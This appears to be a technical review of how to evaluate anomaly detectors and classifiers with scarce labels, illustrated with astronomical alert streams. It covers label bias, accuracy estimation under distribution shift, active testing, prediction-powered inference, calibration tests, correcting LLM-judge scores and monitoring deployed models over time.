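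The Lasair search had 87 finds among 206 candidates and ALeRCE's had 7 among 150, but this roughly ninefold difference in yield doesn't measure how much better Lasair's search was. ALeRCE's experts had to inspect ten candidates from every class, including periodic stars, even if the best candidates in a class were ordinary. Lasair's search counted active galactic nuclei as exotic, although they are common in alert streams. The Fink team does not report how many different objects its experts inspected, so the precision of its search can't be calculated. None of these counts measures how many anomalies a search missed.

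A filter's measured accuracy can depend heavily on how success is defined. *Hostless extragalactic transients in Fink* (Durgesh, Pessi and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a filter that looks for explosions with no visible host galaxy. The filter flagged 877 ZTF objects in 28 months. The paper reports an accuracy of 84%, the share of flagged objects that were neither outbursts of stars in the Milky Way nor moving stars. But only 65 of the 877, or 7%, still had no visible host after the team checked deeper images and catalogues.

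This filter has processed Rubin's alerts since February 2026. It compares images and does not compute an anomaly score. The team reported three candidates from the first alerts. Spectra later showed that two were superluminous supernovae, and a classifier used the third's light curve to assign it to another type of supernova. Three candidates are too few to estimate a success rate. An alert search also misses some events because Rubin's software cannot make a difference image where it has too few template images (*Tails, Trails, and Transients*, 2026).

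### Labels that improve a model misrepresent it

The cases most useful for training a classifier are not typical of the stream, so its accuracy on them does not represent its overall accuracy. Suppose a well-calibrated classifier processes 10,000 alerts, with 98% confidence in its answers for 9,800 of them and 50% for the other 200. Its overall accuracy is about 97%. If uncertainty sampling selects 100 of the 50% alerts for labeling, about half of the classifier's answers for them will be wrong. A team that judged the classifier by these labels would conclude that it was no better than guessing.

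The same labels would fill only the middle of a reliability diagram, so they couldn't be used to check the alerts at 0.98. They would also give the wrong class frequencies. In the experiment by Leoni and colleagues, 45% of the requested labels were type Ia supernovae, almost seven times their share of the stream. Checking only the most promising candidates causes the opposite error, because it leaves out the supernovae that the classifier rejected.

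Ishida and colleagues avoided the problem in their first test by reserving a random fifth of the supernovae for testing and never using them for training. In a simulation, this doesn't use up scarce labels. In a real survey, every label used for testing is one fewer for training, and 300 random alerts from the stream that Leoni and colleagues used would contain only about 20 type Ia supernovae. An estimate of completeness from so few objects has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Statistical corrections can recover some information from biased labels, but only if the team knows how likely each case was to be chosen for labeling.

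Choosing objects at random is also not enough if some of them never get a label. In the live test by Möller and colleagues, 68 of the 178 candidates remained unclassified, mostly because bad weather or other priorities delayed the observations until the objects had faded. The unclassified candidates were mainly faint, so the labels overrepresented bright objects.

Random checks can also help set a detector's threshold. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) describes a system in which people review every input that an OOD detector flags and a random share of those it accepts. The paper defines a false positive as an anomaly that the detector accepts as ordinary, so the system controls the share of anomalies missed. For example, if reviewers find 160 anomalies among the flagged inputs and four in a random 10% of the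 accepted ones, the detector has accepted about 40 anomalies in all, or 20% of about 200. The system chooses a threshold at which this estimate, plus a margin for chance, stays below a limit such as 5%. The guarantee that the true share stays below the limit assumes that the kinds of anomaly do not change.

The usual false-positive rate, the share of ordinary inputs flagged, is easier to control this way because reviewers see every false flag when they check the flagged inputs. Missed anomalies are much harder to count when they are rare. If one in 10,000 accepted inputs is an anomaly, reviewers who check 1,000 accepted inputs at random have about a 10% chance of finding one.

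## How can a detector be evaluated with no labels?

Without labels, a team can estimate a classifier's accuracy on new data only by assuming something about how the data changed. The best methods come within a few percentage points of the true accuracy on some kinds of shift, but they tend to overestimate it, especially when accuracy has dropped sharply. Choosing an anomaly detector without labels is harder. In the largest comparison, no selection strategy beat using a standard detector, and tests on invented anomalies help mainly when those anomalies resemble real ones.

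### No method works for every shift

Suppose a classifier sorts a new stream into "supernova" and "other", and nobody checks its answers. Two cases are possible:

- Every answer is right, so the accuracy is 100%.
- Every true label is the opposite of the answer, so the accuracy is 0%.

The inputs and outputs are the same in both cases, so a method without labels must give the same estimate for both. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even someone who knew the complete distributions of the old labelled data and the new inputs could not work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data, unless assumptions about the shift left only one possible P(y | x) for that data.

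Two reasonable assumptions can also fit the unlabelled data equally well and give conflicting estimates of accuracy. Suppose half of the old alerts were supernovae, and 90% of supernovae but only 30% of other objects were bright. A classifier that labels bright alerts as supernovae and dim ones as other objects is then right 80% of the time. In the new stream, the share of bright alerts falls from 60% to 42%. Under covariate shift, an alert of a given brightness is as likely as before to be a supernova, and the accuracy rises to 82%. Under label shift, the same fraction of each class is bright as before, so supernovae must have become rarer, and the accuracy falls to 74%.

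### Estimating accuracy from confidence

The simplest estimate of a classifier's accuracy on new data is its average confidence, the mean of its top probabilities. This estimate is correct if the classifier is calibrated on the new data, but shifts often make it miscalibrated. Another method, difference of confidences, subtracts the drop in average confidence from the known accuracy on the old data.

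Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence, or ATC:

1. Measure the classifier's error rate on old labelled data that it was not trained on.
2. Find a threshold such that the same share of those examples have a confidence below it.
3. Use the share of new inputs below that threshold as the estimated error rate.

The table shows ten old alerts, eight of which the classifier got right, and ten new ones.

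| | Top probabilities | Average | Below 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old alerts | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.87 | 2 |
| New alerts | 0.97, 0.94, 0.91, 0.88, 0.83, 0.78, 0.72, 0.68, 0.61, 0.58 | 0.79 | 4 |

The old error rate was 20%, so two old alerts must fall below the threshold, and a threshold of 0.75 does this. They do not have to be the two that the classifier got wrong, because only the counts have to match. Four of the new alerts are below 0.75, so ATC estimates an accuracy of 60%. Average confidence gives 79%, and difference of confidences gives 80% minus 8 points, or 72%.

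A fourth method trains two networks independently on the same data and estimates the error rate as the share of new inputs on which they disagree. This doubles the computation needed for training, and it misses any mistake that both networks make.

Garg and colleagues compared these methods on images and text. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, after temperature scaling on old data. The version of ATC in the table measures confidence by entropy instead of the top probability.

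| Data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Two networks | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 11.9 | 11.1 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Nonliving-26, same kinds of object | 16.1 | 15.6 | 16.6 | 10.3 |
| Nonliving-26, new kinds of object | 29.9 | 29.3 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

Nonliving-26 sorts photographs of objects into 26 broad classes. In the last row, these classes contain kinds of object that were absent from training, and even ATC is off by 18 points on average. An astronomical survey would face a similar problem if it began to detect a new subtype of a familiar supernova class.

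ATC also depends on an assumption about the shift, but that assumption is hard to state for real data. In a simple mathematical model, Garg and colleagues show that ATC estimates accuracy exactly if only the strength of a misleading correlation changes, but overestimates it if the informative feature covers a narrower range than before.

### A bound from the largest disagreement

A team deciding whether to keep a classifier in use may prefer a cautious limit to an estimate that is accurate on average. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, derive such a limit by training a second classifier, the critic. The critic learns to agree with the original classifier h on old data and to disagree with it as often as possible on new data. Its answers represent a bad but plausible set of true labels. For a critic h′, the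 disagreement discrepancy is

Δ(h, h′) = disagreement on new data − disagreement on old data

If y* stands for the true labels, the error on new data is exactly the old error plus Δ(h, y*). Nobody can compute Δ(h, y*) without new labels. But if it is no larger than the critic's discrepancy, then with probability at least 1 − δ

new error ≤ old error + Δ(h, h′) + √((n_old + 4n_new) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_old n_new))

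where n_old and n_new are the numbers of examples, and the old error and the discrepancy are measured on those examples.

Suppose the old error is 10%, and the critic disagrees with the classifier on 2% of old alerts and 22% of new ones, a discrepancy of 20 points. With 5,000 alerts of each kind and δ = 0.01, the square-root term adds about 5 points, so the new error is at most 35%. The smallest test sets had only 68 images, for which this term alone exceeds 18 points.

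Rosenfeld and Garg allow only simple critics, which are linear functions of the network's features or class scores. They argue that the true labels are not chosen to make the classifier fail, so the worst simple critic should usually disagree with the classifier more than the true labels do. This argument does not cover pure concept shift, in which the correct labels change but the distribution of inputs does not. If the old and new inputs look the same, no critic can agree with the classifier on the old data and disagree with it on the new, so the discrepancy is close to zero and the bound does not reflect the rise in error.

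The bound was tested on 11 image datasets. The last column of the table shows how often the true error was no higher than the value the method gave.

| Method | Average gap from true accuracy (points) | True error within the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12% |
| ATC | 6.7 | 30% |
| Bound, critic uses class scores | 15.0 | 99% |
| Bound, critic uses all features | 28.1 | 100% |
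| Class scores, no sampling margin | 8.3 | 76% |

ATC was too optimistic in 70% of cases. It is meant to be an estimate rather than a bound, but an unbiased estimate would be too optimistic only about half the time. The gap between ATC's estimate and the true accuracy also grew as the true accuracy fell. The bound was rarely wrong but often much too pessimistic.

The bound on class scores held only 75% of the time for networks trained to make old and new data look alike. That training also makes it harder for a critic to treat the two differently. Finding the worst critic is difficult in any case, because training the critic can only maximise an approximation of the disagreement. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) warns that a poor approximation leads to an underestimate of the disagreement, so the bound may look tighter but be false. The monitoring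 method D3M also relies on disagreement between models.

### Reproducing known faults on old data

A team that knows what has changed can reproduce the change on labelled old data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a music service whose model predicts which subscribers will cancel. Suppose recorded listening falls. Subscribers may really be listening less, which makes them more likely to cancel. Or the software may have failed to match some subscribers to their listening records and filled in zeros, in which case their behaviour hasn't changed.

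Importance weighting, which corrects for covariate shift, treats the whole change in the data as real rather than an effect of how the data were recorded. Optimal transport assumes that only the recording changed, so it pairs new records with similar old ones and copies their labels. The table shows how far each estimate was from the model's true F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.

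| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records fail to match | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works well only for the change it assumes. When both changes occur, each does worse than assuming that nothing has happened.

Leest and colleagues therefore reproduce the two changes separately. If a fault has removed the age from 60% of new records, they delete it from 60% of the old ones and fill the gaps as the deployed software does. They then reweight the old records to match the new population, using only variables that the fault did not affect. Finally, they run the model on the altered records and compare its answers with the known labels.

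The tests used 15 real datasets with simulated faults. When values were missing from the subscription data, the estimated accuracy was off by 3.0 points on average, compared with 4.9 for importance weighting and 13.5 for assuming no change. On 12 benchmark datasets, the corresponding errors were 1.7, 2.6 and 3.4. However, for the F1 score of a loan-default model with missing values, assuming no change gave a slightly more accurate estimate.

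The same procedure can estimate how much a repair would help. In a 12-week demonstration, many records failed to match subscriber profiles in week 6, but fixing this would have improved the model very little. In week 9, correcting a currency error would have produced by far the largest gain.

In week 8 the method missed a sharp drop in performance. The observed cancellation rate had nearly doubled since the week before, and the drop occurred even without the simulated faults. Leest and colleagues did not establish the cause, but the unaffected variables evidently did not capture it. Labels took 37 days to arrive, so a real team would not have learned of the drop until then. A few labels collected sooner could have revealed it. Prediction-powered inference uses such labels to correct an estimate.

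Most of the tests also assumed that engineers had correctly identified every fault. With four faults at once, the estimates became less accurate as more of the faults went unidentified. The approach suits logged changes such as Rubin's replacement of its reliability model, because a team can run the new model on old labelled detections.

### Choosing an anomaly detector

The methods above start from a classifier whose accuracy on old data is known, but a team choosing an anomaly detector may have no labelled anomalies. In *A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2021) tested seven strategies for choosing a detector without labels. They combined eight detection algorithms with various settings to get 297 candidates, and ran them on 39 datasets whose labels they used only to grade the results.

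Three of the strategies judge each detector by itself. The first checks whether the inputs with high scores are easy to separate from the rest, the second whether the scores of ordinary inputs lie close together, and the third whether the scores form two clear groups. Looking only at scores can mislead, because a detector that assigned 0 or 1 at random would produce two perfect groups. The other four strategies look for detectors whose rankings agree with those of the rest, assuming that good detectors resemble each other.

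The table shows the chosen detectors' average precision, which is the area under the curve of precision against completeness. A perfect detector scores 1.

| Choice | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Random candidate | 0.342 |
| High-scoring inputs easy to separate | 0.335 |
| Scores in two clear groups (best measures) | 0.354 |
| Agreement among detectors (best version) | 0.404 |
| Isolation forest with random settings | 0.399 |

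None of the three strategies that judge detectors individually was significantly better than choosing a detector at random. The separation test also took more than 16 days on the largest dataset. Agreement beat a random choice, but it was not significantly better than an isolation forest with random settings. A team using agreement would have to train the whole pool of detectors to gain almost nothing over an isolation forest, which trains very quickly. Ma and colleagues conclude that none of the strategies would be useful in practice.

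The candidates included better detectors than the isolation forest, which was only about as good as the 84th-best on each dataset. Some other type of detector beat it on 28 of the 39 datasets.

A team could also use earlier labelled datasets to choose a detector. It would record the size, number of features and other basic properties of many datasets, then train a program to predict from these properties which detector works best. Fung, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Selection of Anomaly Detectors in the Absence of Labeled Validation Data*, note that this requires many related datasets with labels, which has limited it to tabular data. A team with a new telescope, for example, would find few datasets with labelled anomalies from earlier telescopes. The method also fails if the new data differ too much from the earlier datasets.

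### Testing detectors on invented anomalies

Fung and colleagues instead make artificial anomalies from ordinary images and choose the detector that finds them best. One technique uses an image generator to blend two ordinary images, and the other cuts out part of an image and pastes it elsewhere. They chose among ten networks on 329 tasks, each with one bird species, flower species or industrial product as the ordinary class. The table shows results for the harder version of the tasks, where the anomalies came from the class or defect type that was hardest to detect.

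| Data | Tasks | Best network chosen, blended images | Expected from guessing | AUROC, chosen network | AUROC, largest network | AUROC, best network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 200 | 66 | 20 | 0.737 | 0.653 | 0.826 |
| Flowers | 102 | 59 | 10 | 0.967 | 0.956 | 0.990 |
| Industrial (MVTec-AD) | 15 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.670 | 0.716 | 0.785 |
| Industrial (VisA) | 12 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.643 | 0.636 | 0.752 |

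Blended images worked well for birds and flowers, since blending two birds gives something like another species. For industrial products, using them identified the best network in only four of 27 tasks, about as often as guessing would, and cutting and pasting did so in three. A real defect in a product may be a single bent pin, which leaves the image almost unchanged. According to a caption in the paper, AUROCs were higher than those of the simple alternatives in every setting, but the paper's MVTec-AD figures contradict this.

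Invented anomalies also have to be hard enough to detect. Nearly every network had an AUROC close to 1 on unrelated photographs, so that test could not show which network was better.

*Unsupervised Model Selection for Time-series Anomaly Detection* (Goswami, Challu and colleagues, 2022) tests a similar approach on measurements over time, such as heartbeats and server loads. It ranks 19 detectors on ten datasets using 17 surrogate measures that need no labels. Five are prediction errors, nine measure how well the detectors find injected anomalies such as noise or a change of speed, and three measure agreement between detectors.

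Choosing detectors by their performance on injected anomalies worked best. Choosing them by their agreement with other detectors worked worst, probably because bad detectors often agreed with each other. Choosing by prediction error did significantly worse than choosing at random on four of the ten datasets. Prediction error can mislead because a model may predict anomalies well too, as Muthukrishna and colleagues' neural network did with unfamiliar supernovae.

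The most successful procedure ranked the detectors by five of the injection measures and used the ranking that agreed most with the others. Compared with choosing the detector that did best on a labelled 20% of each dataset, this procedure was significantly better on one dataset and never significantly worse. That is a low standard, because choosing with those labels beat a random choice on only four of the ten datasets. Goswami and colleagues also used labels from these datasets to select the five measures, so the procedure was not fully label-free. They argue that the same five should work elsewhere, but this needs testing on new data.

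### Simulated surveys and injected events

Astronomers use simulated events on a much larger scale. In PLAsTiCC, a public contest in 2018, entrants received simulated light curves representing three years of Rubin observations. About 8,000 objects were labelled, mostly bright, nearby ones like those that get spectra, and entrants had to classify some 3.5 million others. The larger set included objects from rare classes missing from the labelled set, which entrants were supposed to classify as "other". Villar and colleagues took the events for their anomaly search from this simulation.

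Every object in a simulation has a known label, so astronomers can measure purity, completeness and calibration for each class, even the rarest. But the results depend on how accurately the simulation models the sky and the telescope. Some rare classes were modelled mainly from theory, because astronomers had seen few or no examples. The proportions of the classes, which affect purity, may also be wrong, as they probably are for active galactic nuclei.

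Injecting artificial events into real data avoids part of this problem. The background contains real noise, clouds and camera faults, which simulators might leave out. Astronomers add a star of known brightness to a real image, run the usual software and check whether it detects the star. Repeating this at many brightnesses shows how the fraction detected falls for fainter stars. Acero-Cuellar and colleagues used such stars to test Rubin's reliability model. But injected stars alone can't show how many of the software's other detections are false, because nobody has labelled those.

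A detector that does well on invented anomalies may do worse on real ones, because the two may differ in kind. Suppose detector A catches 95% of sudden flashes and 20% of slow changes, while detector B catches 70% of flashes and 60% of slow changes. A team that tests only with invented flashes will choose A. If real anomalies are half flashes and half slow changes, A catches 57.5% of them and B catches 65%.

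A detector may also learn to recognise traces of the injection, such as the sharp edge of a pasted patch, which real anomalies lack. The test treats any real anomalies already in the data as normal, so a detector's score drops when it flags them. Benchmarks can hide these problems if they also contain artificial anomalies. Goswami and colleagues suspect that injected noise worked well partly because the makers of the main benchmark had added noise and distortion to 100 of its 250 series.

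An injection test is more trustworthy when the likely anomalies are known. Injected changes of speed worked well on breathing data, where slowed breathing is a common anomaly and can indicate sleep apnoea. Failures are also easier to interpret than successes. If a detector misses supernovae of a certain brightness injected into real images, it will probably miss similar real ones, but finding them all is little evidence that it would detect an object nobody thought to inject.

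## What can a few hundred labels establish?

A few hundred labels on randomly chosen cases can establish a system's overall error rate, or the share of its flags that are correct, to within a few percentage points. They cannot show how many rare anomalies a detector misses, and they measure calibration only roughly. Choosing the cases carefully or supplementing the labels with a model's predictions reduces the number of labels needed, but usually by a factor of four or less.

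### Random samples

Suppose an expert checks 300 randomly chosen answers and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The expert can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. In general, n labels without an error give an upper limit of about 3/n. One error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

When errors are more common, the estimate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). If 30 of the 300 answers are wrong, the estimated error rate is 10%, with a 95% margin of about 3.4 percentage points either way. Halving that margin takes four times as many labels. The margin hardly depends on the size of the stream, so 300 random labels give nearly the same precision for seven million alerts as for 10,000.

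Measuring precision takes just as few labels, because an expert can check a random sample of the flags. If 240 of 300 sampled flags are real anomalies, the precision is 80%, give or take 4.5 points. Recall, which astronomers call completeness, is harder to measure, because someone has to find the anomalies among the inputs that the detector did not flag.

Suppose a detector processes a million alerts and flags 1,000, of which 300 are real anomalies. It misses another 100, about one in 10,000 of the unflagged alerts, so its recall is 75%. An expert who checks 300 random unflagged alerts will almost certainly find no anomaly. The upper limit on the rate of missed anomalies is then 1%, or almost 10,000 alerts, so the recall could be anywhere from 3% to 100%. The expert would have to check about 30,000 unflagged alerts to expect to find three anomalies. If the expert found exactly three, the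 recall could still be anywhere from about 51% to 94%.

### Choosing which cases to check

Stratified sampling divides the cases into groups, samples each group at random and weights the results by the groups' true sizes. Suppose a classifier is confident about 90% of alerts and wrong on 2% of them, and uncertain about the other 10% and wrong on 40% of those. Its overall error rate is 5.8%. The best split of 300 labels puts 216 in the confident group and 84 in the uncertain one. If the expert finds four and 34 errors, respectively, the raw error rate is 12.7%, but the weighted estimate is

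0.9 × 4/216 + 0.1 × 34/84 = 5.7%

These 300 labels are about as informative as 535 random ones. But most of the labels still have to go to the confident group. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that checking too many low-confidence outputs can leave confident errors underrepresented.

Importance-weighted sampling gives every case its own probability of being chosen and a weight that falls as that probability rises. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, choose cases one at a time and update the probabilities as labels arrive. Their estimate of the average loss is

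R = (1/M) Σ_m v_m ℓ_m

v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1) q_m) − 1]

Here N is the number of available cases, M the number of labels, and q_m the probability that the method chose the m-th case. To estimate an error rate, set the loss ℓ_m to 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The weights come from *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) and fully remove the selection bias on average over repeated samples. Under random sampling, q_m is 1/(N − m + 1), so the bracket is zero and every weight is 1.

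The variance depends on how well the selection probabilities match the losses. With 10,000 cases and 300 labels, the first case chosen has a weight of 0.22 if its selection probability was five times the random rate, and 9.7 if it was a tenth of the random rate. At a weight of 9.7, a single misclassified case adds 3.2 percentage points to the estimated error rate. Kossen and colleagues therefore set a minimum probability for every case.

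Ideally, the probability would be proportional to the loss, but the loss is unknown until the label arrives. The method therefore estimates the loss with a surrogate, a model that predicts the labels. For error rates, the probability is proportional to the surrogate's estimate of the chance that the classifier is wrong. Unlike active learning, the method does not discount ambiguous cases, because noise also causes errors.

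An ensemble worked well as the surrogate. On two simpler image datasets, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling to do equally well, and on CIFAR-100 it needed about half as many. But when the team trained a network on only 250 images and used the network's own uncertainty to choose the test cases, the estimates were worse than with random sampling, because this method rarely chose the cases where the network was confident but wrong.

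The same weakness limits the search for missed anomalies. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant, 2020) develops adaptive importance sampling for classes as rare as one in a million, and reports smaller average errors than earlier methods for the same number of labels. This can help a lot if the detector gives the anomalies it misses fairly high scores. Suppose 80 of the 100 missed anomalies are among the 9,000 unflagged alerts with the highest scores. Checking 1,000 of those would reveal about nine. The other 20 are among the remaining 990,000 alerts, where a few hundred labels could not rule out thousands of missed anomalies.

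### Prediction-powered inference

A model's predictions can also reduce the number of labels needed without affecting which cases are chosen. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine predictions for many unlabelled cases with a correction measured on a few labelled ones. If Y is the true label and f(X) the prediction, then

E[Y] = E[f(X)] − E[f(X) − Y]

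The first average on the right needs no labels, so N unlabelled cases can estimate it precisely. The second is the predictions' average error, which n labelled cases estimate. This gives

estimate = (1/N) Σ f(x̃_j) − (1/n) Σ (f(x_i) − y_i)

with a 95% margin of 1.96 √(σ²_{f−Y}/n + σ²_f/N), where x̃_j are the unlabelled inputs and the σ² are variances.

Suppose a classifier labels 23% of 100,000 alerts as supernovae. An expert checks 300 other random alerts and finds 66 supernovae. The classifier missed six of these and wrongly labelled 12 other objects as supernovae, so it overestimated the share of supernovae by (12 − 6)/300, or 2 percentage points. Subtracting this from 23% gives a corrected estimate of 21%, give or take 2.8 points. The expert's labels alone give 22%, give or take 4.7 points, and about 850 labels would be needed to match the smaller margin.

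With a constant prediction, the method is no more precise than labels alone, because f − Y varies as much as Y. If the classifier called a random 22% of alerts supernovae, f − Y would have twice the variance of Y, and the margin would be about 40% wider than with labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by multiplying the predictions by a weight λ, which is estimated from the data and is near zero when the predictions are useless. With many unlabelled cases and the best weight, the estimate's variance is (1 − ρ²) times that from labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between prediction and label.

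A classifier's own answers also can't help estimate its error rate, because if we treat them as the true labels, the predicted error is zero for every case. The team needs something that predicts the classifier's mistakes, such as a second model. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 5% of alerts, and a second model disagrees with it on half of those and on 2% of the rest. The squared correlation between the disagreements and the classifier's errors is then about 0.26, so the best weight saves about a quarter of the labels.

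On six real datasets, the standard method needed 1.2 to 2.5 times as many labels as the method of Angelopoulos and colleagues to reach the same conclusion. For example, to show that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms, their method needed 189 labels instead of 449. Treating predictions as true labels gave intervals that missed the true value on every dataset.

In these tests, the labelled cases were random samples of the whole dataset. Spectra are not random samples, so a correction based on them would mostly describe bright objects. The model must also not have been trained on the labels used for the correction. When the same few labels are needed for both training and correction, Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, split them into parts. They train several models, each on all but one part, and correct each model on the part it has not seen.

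In *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) combine this correction with active testing. They choose cases whose loss is likely to differ most from the predicted loss. If predicted and true losses vary by similar amounts, λ = 1 reduces the variance only when the two estimates built from them have a correlation above 0.5, and λ = 0.5 only when the correlation is above 0.25. Below those levels, the predictions increase the variance.

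### Calibration error from few labels

The table shows how much expected calibration error (ECE) chance alone produces, on average, for a perfectly calibrated classifier. The classifier's probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every bin holds the same number of labels.

| Labels | 10 bins | 100 bins |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.058 | 0.185 |
| 3,000 | 0.018 | 0.057 |
| 30,000 | 0.006 | 0.018 |

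An ECE of 0.06 from 300 labels is therefore no evidence of miscalibration. Using fewer bins reduces this bias but hides real errors. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which a classifier outputs 0.25 or 0.75 at random and half of the cases are positive whichever it outputs. The true calibration error is 0.25, but with a single bin the estimate is zero.

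*Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) derives how much extra bins weaken a test of calibration. For small errors, the signal-to-noise ratio is roughly nε²/√(2B), where n is the number of labels, B the number of bins and ε the binned error. Using four times as many bins halves the ratio, and if the error is half as large, keeping the same ratio takes four times as many labels. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) notes that no number of bins is best for every dataset.

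Rare high scores are the hardest to check. If one alert in 1,000 gets a probability above 0.9, a random sample of 300 alerts has a 74% chance of containing none of them. An empty bin adds nothing to the total in the usual formula for binned calibration error, set out in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), so it counts as perfectly calibrated.

A team can avoid this by sampling within the bin. Suppose it checks 100 randomly chosen alerts with probabilities near 0.95 and finds that 88 are supernovae. If the probabilities were calibrated, a result this low would occur less than 1% of the time. So the team can detect overconfidence in one important range of scores with 100 labels, but would probably miss it with 300 labels spread over the whole stream.

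### The Brier score and calibration tests

The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower is better. It needs no bins, and a random sample estimates it without bias. But it depends on both calibration and how well the classifier separates the classes. The invented classifier in the first section's table has a Brier score of about 0.144. A classifier that always answered 0.33 would be perfectly calibrated but have a worse score, 0.221.

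Miscalibration accounts for only 0.006 of that classifier's Brier score of 0.144. With 300 labels, the score has a standard error of about 0.013, so the Brier score alone would not reveal the miscalibration.

A calibration test instead estimates how likely the observed results would be if the stated probabilities were correct. The simplest one compares the number of events with the sum of the probabilities:

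z = (Σy − Σp) / √(Σp(1 − p))

For 300 alerts in the same proportions as that table, the classifier predicts 119.4 supernovae and the expert finds 99. The denominator is 6.3, so z is −3.3. A calibrated classifier would produce a z this far from zero in about one of 1,000 samples. The test is sensitive here because the classifier overstates the probability in every bin. It would miss a classifier that overstates high probabilities and understates low ones by the same total amount, and it does not show how large the error is in any one bin.

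### Model judges corrected by human labels

Developers of language models often have another model judge the answers, since people can check only a few. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct the judge's score with human labels. If the judge accepts a share q₁ of correct answers and rejects a share q₀ of incorrect ones, and accepts a share p̂ overall, the estimated accuracy is

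θ = (p̂ + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The earlier estimate of the share of supernovae under label shift used the same calculation. With q₀ = 0.7 and q₁ = 0.9, a model that is right 60% of the time gets a raw score of 66%. The next table compares the margins for this example with 200 human labels and a very large number of judged answers.

| Method | Expected estimate | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
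| Judge alone | 66% | Close to 0 |
| Human labels alone | 60% | 6.8 |
| Correction by q₀ and q₁ (100 labels each) | 60% | 8.4 |
| Prediction-powered, best weight | 60% | 5.3 |

The judge's score is precise but wrong. Correcting it with q₀ and q₁ gives a less precise estimate than using the human labels alone, because the correction uses those labels only to measure the judge's errors. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this problem. If q₀ and q₁ are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 before their method can beat human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between models' answers, was good enough, although one judge was good enough on an easier benchmark.

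They also state that about 200 labels can give an interval narrower than 0.1. But their example has a raw score of 0.3, which at these error rates corresponds to an accuracy of zero. At an accuracy of 60%, the interval would be about 0.17 wide.

Their correction has the advantage of still working if the model's accuracy changes, as long as the judge's two error rates stay the same. Suppose the human labels come from an older set of answers, 75% of them correct. The judge's two kinds of error cancel on that set, so prediction-powered inference with a weight of 1 would make no correction and report 66% for the new answers. Prediction-powered inference is therefore the better choice for a team with fresh random labels, but a team that must reuse old labels may do better with the correction based on error rates.

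Using the judge's scores without correction is much worse. In one comparison of models in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), intervals based on the raw scores never contained the true value when the judge's bias was substantial, while corrected intervals contained it about as often as intended.

Raw scores can also mislead even when the judge agrees closely with humans. In simulations for *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) found that, for many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". Even a slight bias towards one system can produce a statistically significant difference when the judge scores thousands of answers.

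Arawjo recommends using a judge only if its squared correlation with human labels is at least 0.4. At 0.4, 300 labels combined with the judge give an estimate about as precise as 500 labels alone. The judge in the table falls just short, at 0.39. Arawjo's software, *evalstats*, reports no statistics with fewer than 15 human labels. These intervals are meant for a single evaluation. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extends prediction-powered inference to repeated checks.

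## How is a deployed model monitored for deterioration over time?

A team can monitor a model continuously with a test that accounts for repeated looks at the data. With a steady supply of correct labels, such a test can limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, whatever kind of shift occurs. Methods that use no labels detect many harmful shifts, but their guarantees depend on assumptions that unlabelled data cannot confirm.

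### Why a daily test raises false alarms

Suppose a team tests every night whether a classifier's error rate has risen, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If nothing changes and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 nights is

1 − 0.95³⁰ = 0.79

When each test uses all the data gathered so far, instead of only the latest night's, the tests overlap. The chance of a false alarm grows more slowly as a result, but it still grows. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this with a standard confidence limit that should fail 10% of the time. It failed at that rate when they checked it once, but when they rechecked it as data arrived, the share of runs with at least one failure soon exceeded 10%.

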